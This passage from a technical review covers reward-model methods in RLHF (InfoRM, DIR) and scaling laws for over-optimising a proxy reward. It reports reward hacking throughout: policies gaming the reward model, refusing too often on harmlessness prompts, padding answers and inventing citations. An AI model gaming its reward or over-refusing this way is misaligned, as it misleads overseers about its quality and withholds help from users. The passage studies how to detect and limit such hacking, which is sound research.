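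*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the index with a statistical test. The test measures distance in each direction relative to how much the starting policy's responses vary in that direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as half a unit where responses typically vary by 1, and as five units where they vary by only 0.1. The test flags a response if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should be as far away, and the new signal is the share of responses flagged. In tests with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for ordinary reward models.

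Both signals measure how unusual a response is, and an unusual response may be very good. The evidence that outliers are bad comes from using GPT-4 to check for known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that missed the point, so a hack that GPT-4 failed to detect would not be counted. The signals also cannot detect anything that the bottleneck has removed, such as the difference between real and invented citations when raters approve of both equally.

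The 2025 paper also uses the distance as a penalty during policy training, in place of the KL penalty. This made a large difference on harmlessness prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, excluding ties.

| Language model | InfoRM alone: won | Lost | InfoRM with distance penalty: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
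| Llama2-7B | 34.9% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 32.9% | 45.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 37.8% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 18.8% |

On prompts about harmlessness, InfoRM without the distance penalty did worse than the ordinary reward model for two of the four language models. Miao and colleagues say some hacking remained on these prompts, although InfoRM had eliminated visible hacking on prompts about helpfulness. One possible reason is that refusing to answer predicts harmlessness labels well, so the bottleneck would keep refusal as a feature and the policy could learn to refuse too often.

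### Removing a bias by name

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that a general bottleneck cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because its objective does not specify that bias. Their method, DIR, requires the developer to name one. It trains the reward model to predict people's choices while limiting the mutual information between its embeddings and the named attribute.

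For length, the attribute is whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. A small classifier predicts this from the difference between the two embeddings. The penalty is the average log probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, minus the average it gives to answers drawn at random from other pairs. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier is right 80% of the time and always gives its prediction a probability of 80%. The penalty is then 0.60 bits, which overestimates the true mutual information of 0.28 bits. If the classifier does no better than chance, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model, so the estimate is updated as the embeddings change.

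DIR was very effective against biases that Li and colleagues deliberately added to the training data. They took 71,600 comparisons and added pairs of responses that were identical except for formatting, always marking the formatted one as better. Pairs with bold type made up only 0.7% of the training data, and pairs with lists 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on three parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on a fourth.

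The results for length, an unplanted bias, were much weaker. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. The preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the bias may have come from the language model that the reward model started as. In that case, cleaning the labels would not have removed it.

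Li and colleagues also compared DIR with InfoRM. In one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to one response in 40% of the training pairs, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. The phrase's location provides about 0.05 bits of information per comparison about which response people preferred, so a bottleneck can discard it with little loss. They then added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair. The ordinary reward model picked the better response 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. InfoRM thus achieved about three quarters of DIR's improvement without anyone specifying what to remove.

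InfoRM did not help when Li and colleagues used the reward models to train policies. Across nine benchmarks of knowledge and skill, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.8% before training, 62.8% after training with InfoRM and 66.2% after training with DIR. About three quarters of DIR's gain came from a single trivia benchmark. DIR improved a second language model's average by a similar amount, with the gain spread over more benchmarks.

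### What is the bottleneck removing?

To study reward models trained on safety preferences, Liu and Shukla used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an internal representation into features that researchers can try to interpret. They trained one on the representation just before the bottleneck and another on the representation just after it, to see which features survived at each strength of compression. Spurious features disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also weakened. On RewardBench, ordinary reward models had a higher average score than the best of the compressed ones.

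Miao and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when InfoRM scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than ordinary reward models on the same benchmark. The training data may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues used comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Liu and Shukla used data about safety. Features that matter for judging mathematics or prose would predict few choices in a safety dataset, so a bottleneck would tend to remove them.

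These experiments reduce hacking by adding compression, but they do not necessarily contradict the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which concerns the loss of information about people's values. A bottleneck discards information about the response, and this does no harm if people do not care about that information. The bottleneck also cannot restore anything that the labels left out.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that a reward model becomes easier to exploit whenever it holds fewer bits. Wang and colleagues list limited model capacity among the causes of compression, which suggests that a larger reward model should help. In the InfoRM simulations, a larger reward model did help, but adding the bottleneck helped more.

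Whether compression is harmful depends on which features it removes, and the methods choose them differently. InfoRM selects features by how well they predict the labels, so it may drop an important feature that rarely affects people's choices. DIR removes only the biases on a developer's list, which leaves in place any the developer hasn't thought of.

### How much can optimisation gain?

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured when optimisation stops helping. They used a gold model to stand in for the true reward and tracked its score as a policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. They also varied the number of comparisons, but found no clean law for its effect.

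Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Their model treats optimisation as a search for the best of many random draws. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The policy sees the M labels and the list of suitable responses, and then picks one.

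The KL budget limits the gain in reward through the square-root bound from the previous section, applied to the reward instead of the error. The starting policy chooses independently of the rewards, so the reward of its choice is Gaussian, and the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The limit from the data takes a few more steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
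2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the new prompt. At best, the policy picks the one with the highest reward, or gains nothing if all of them are below average. Call this best possible gain Z.
3. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials. For any positive t, therefore, E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
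5. The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the gain is at most σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, about 6,000 of the compared responses could suit a new prompt, and the gain is at most 4.2σ. A KL budget of 8.7 nats allows that gain, so under this bound a larger budget doesn't help.

When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the amount of data to roughly the fourth power. For example, the limit is 3.0σ when 2pM is 100. Raising it to 6.1σ takes a million times as many comparisons, which brings 2pM to 100 million. If the KL budget is the limit instead, doubling the gain requires only four times the budget.

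Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain of this form. They choose about √(2M) responses, compare every pair to get a full ranking, and select the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For very large datasets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, but the gap is larger in the example. With 300,000 comparisons, the method ranks 774 responses. About eight of these suit a given prompt, and the best of eight is only about 1.4σ above average.

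### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels, and used each one to select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation, and fitted several formulas to the results. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each formula explains, for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

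| Gain grows with | 0.6B model, exact labels | 0.6B model, noisy labels | 4B model, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| log M | 0.988 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| √M | 0.795 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| M | 0.564 | 0.527 | 0.476 |

Across all tests with exact labels, the square root of log M explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, it explained 94.7% to 96.3%. Best-of-n sampling gave similar results.

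The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It barely distinguishes √log M from log M, because the two are almost linearly related over this range (R² of about 0.998). Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger reward models with exact labels but were inconclusive for the smallest. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so the fourth-power rule comes from the theory, not the measurements.

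Larger datasets also covered more prompts and involved more training. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and each update of the network used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. The slow growth could therefore partly reflect the variety of prompts or the length of training.

The experiment also departs from the theory, which assumes that labels carry no information about responses that nobody compared. The test used new responses to new prompts, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. The reward models did produce gains, because they generalise from one response to another. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but they do not measure it. The results support the shape of the curve more than the explanation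 for it.

### Why does the true reward fall?

The law suggests how much optimisation a dataset can support. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM) and warn that beyond it the policy risks over-optimising the proxy. A developer who does not know p cannot calculate this budget, but can still work out how it should change with more data, because ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats whatever p is.

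Their theorem does not show that the true reward will fall. In the proof, the proxy reward of each response is its expected true reward given the labels. Any policy that uses only those labels therefore has equal expected true and proxy rewards, so a larger KL budget cannot make the optimal policy worse. The gain levels off once the policy has used all the information in the labels. Similarly, the reward model that did not distinguish valid proofs from fabricated ones was harmless because its score was the correct average across both kinds.

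The true reward falls only if the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation favours. A trained network can overrate them because it is not an exact average over everything consistent with the labels. The law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply the true reward falls afterwards, or whether the policy pads its answers, refuses too often or invents citations. These outcomes depend on how the network generalises, which the number of comparisons and the KL budget do not determine.
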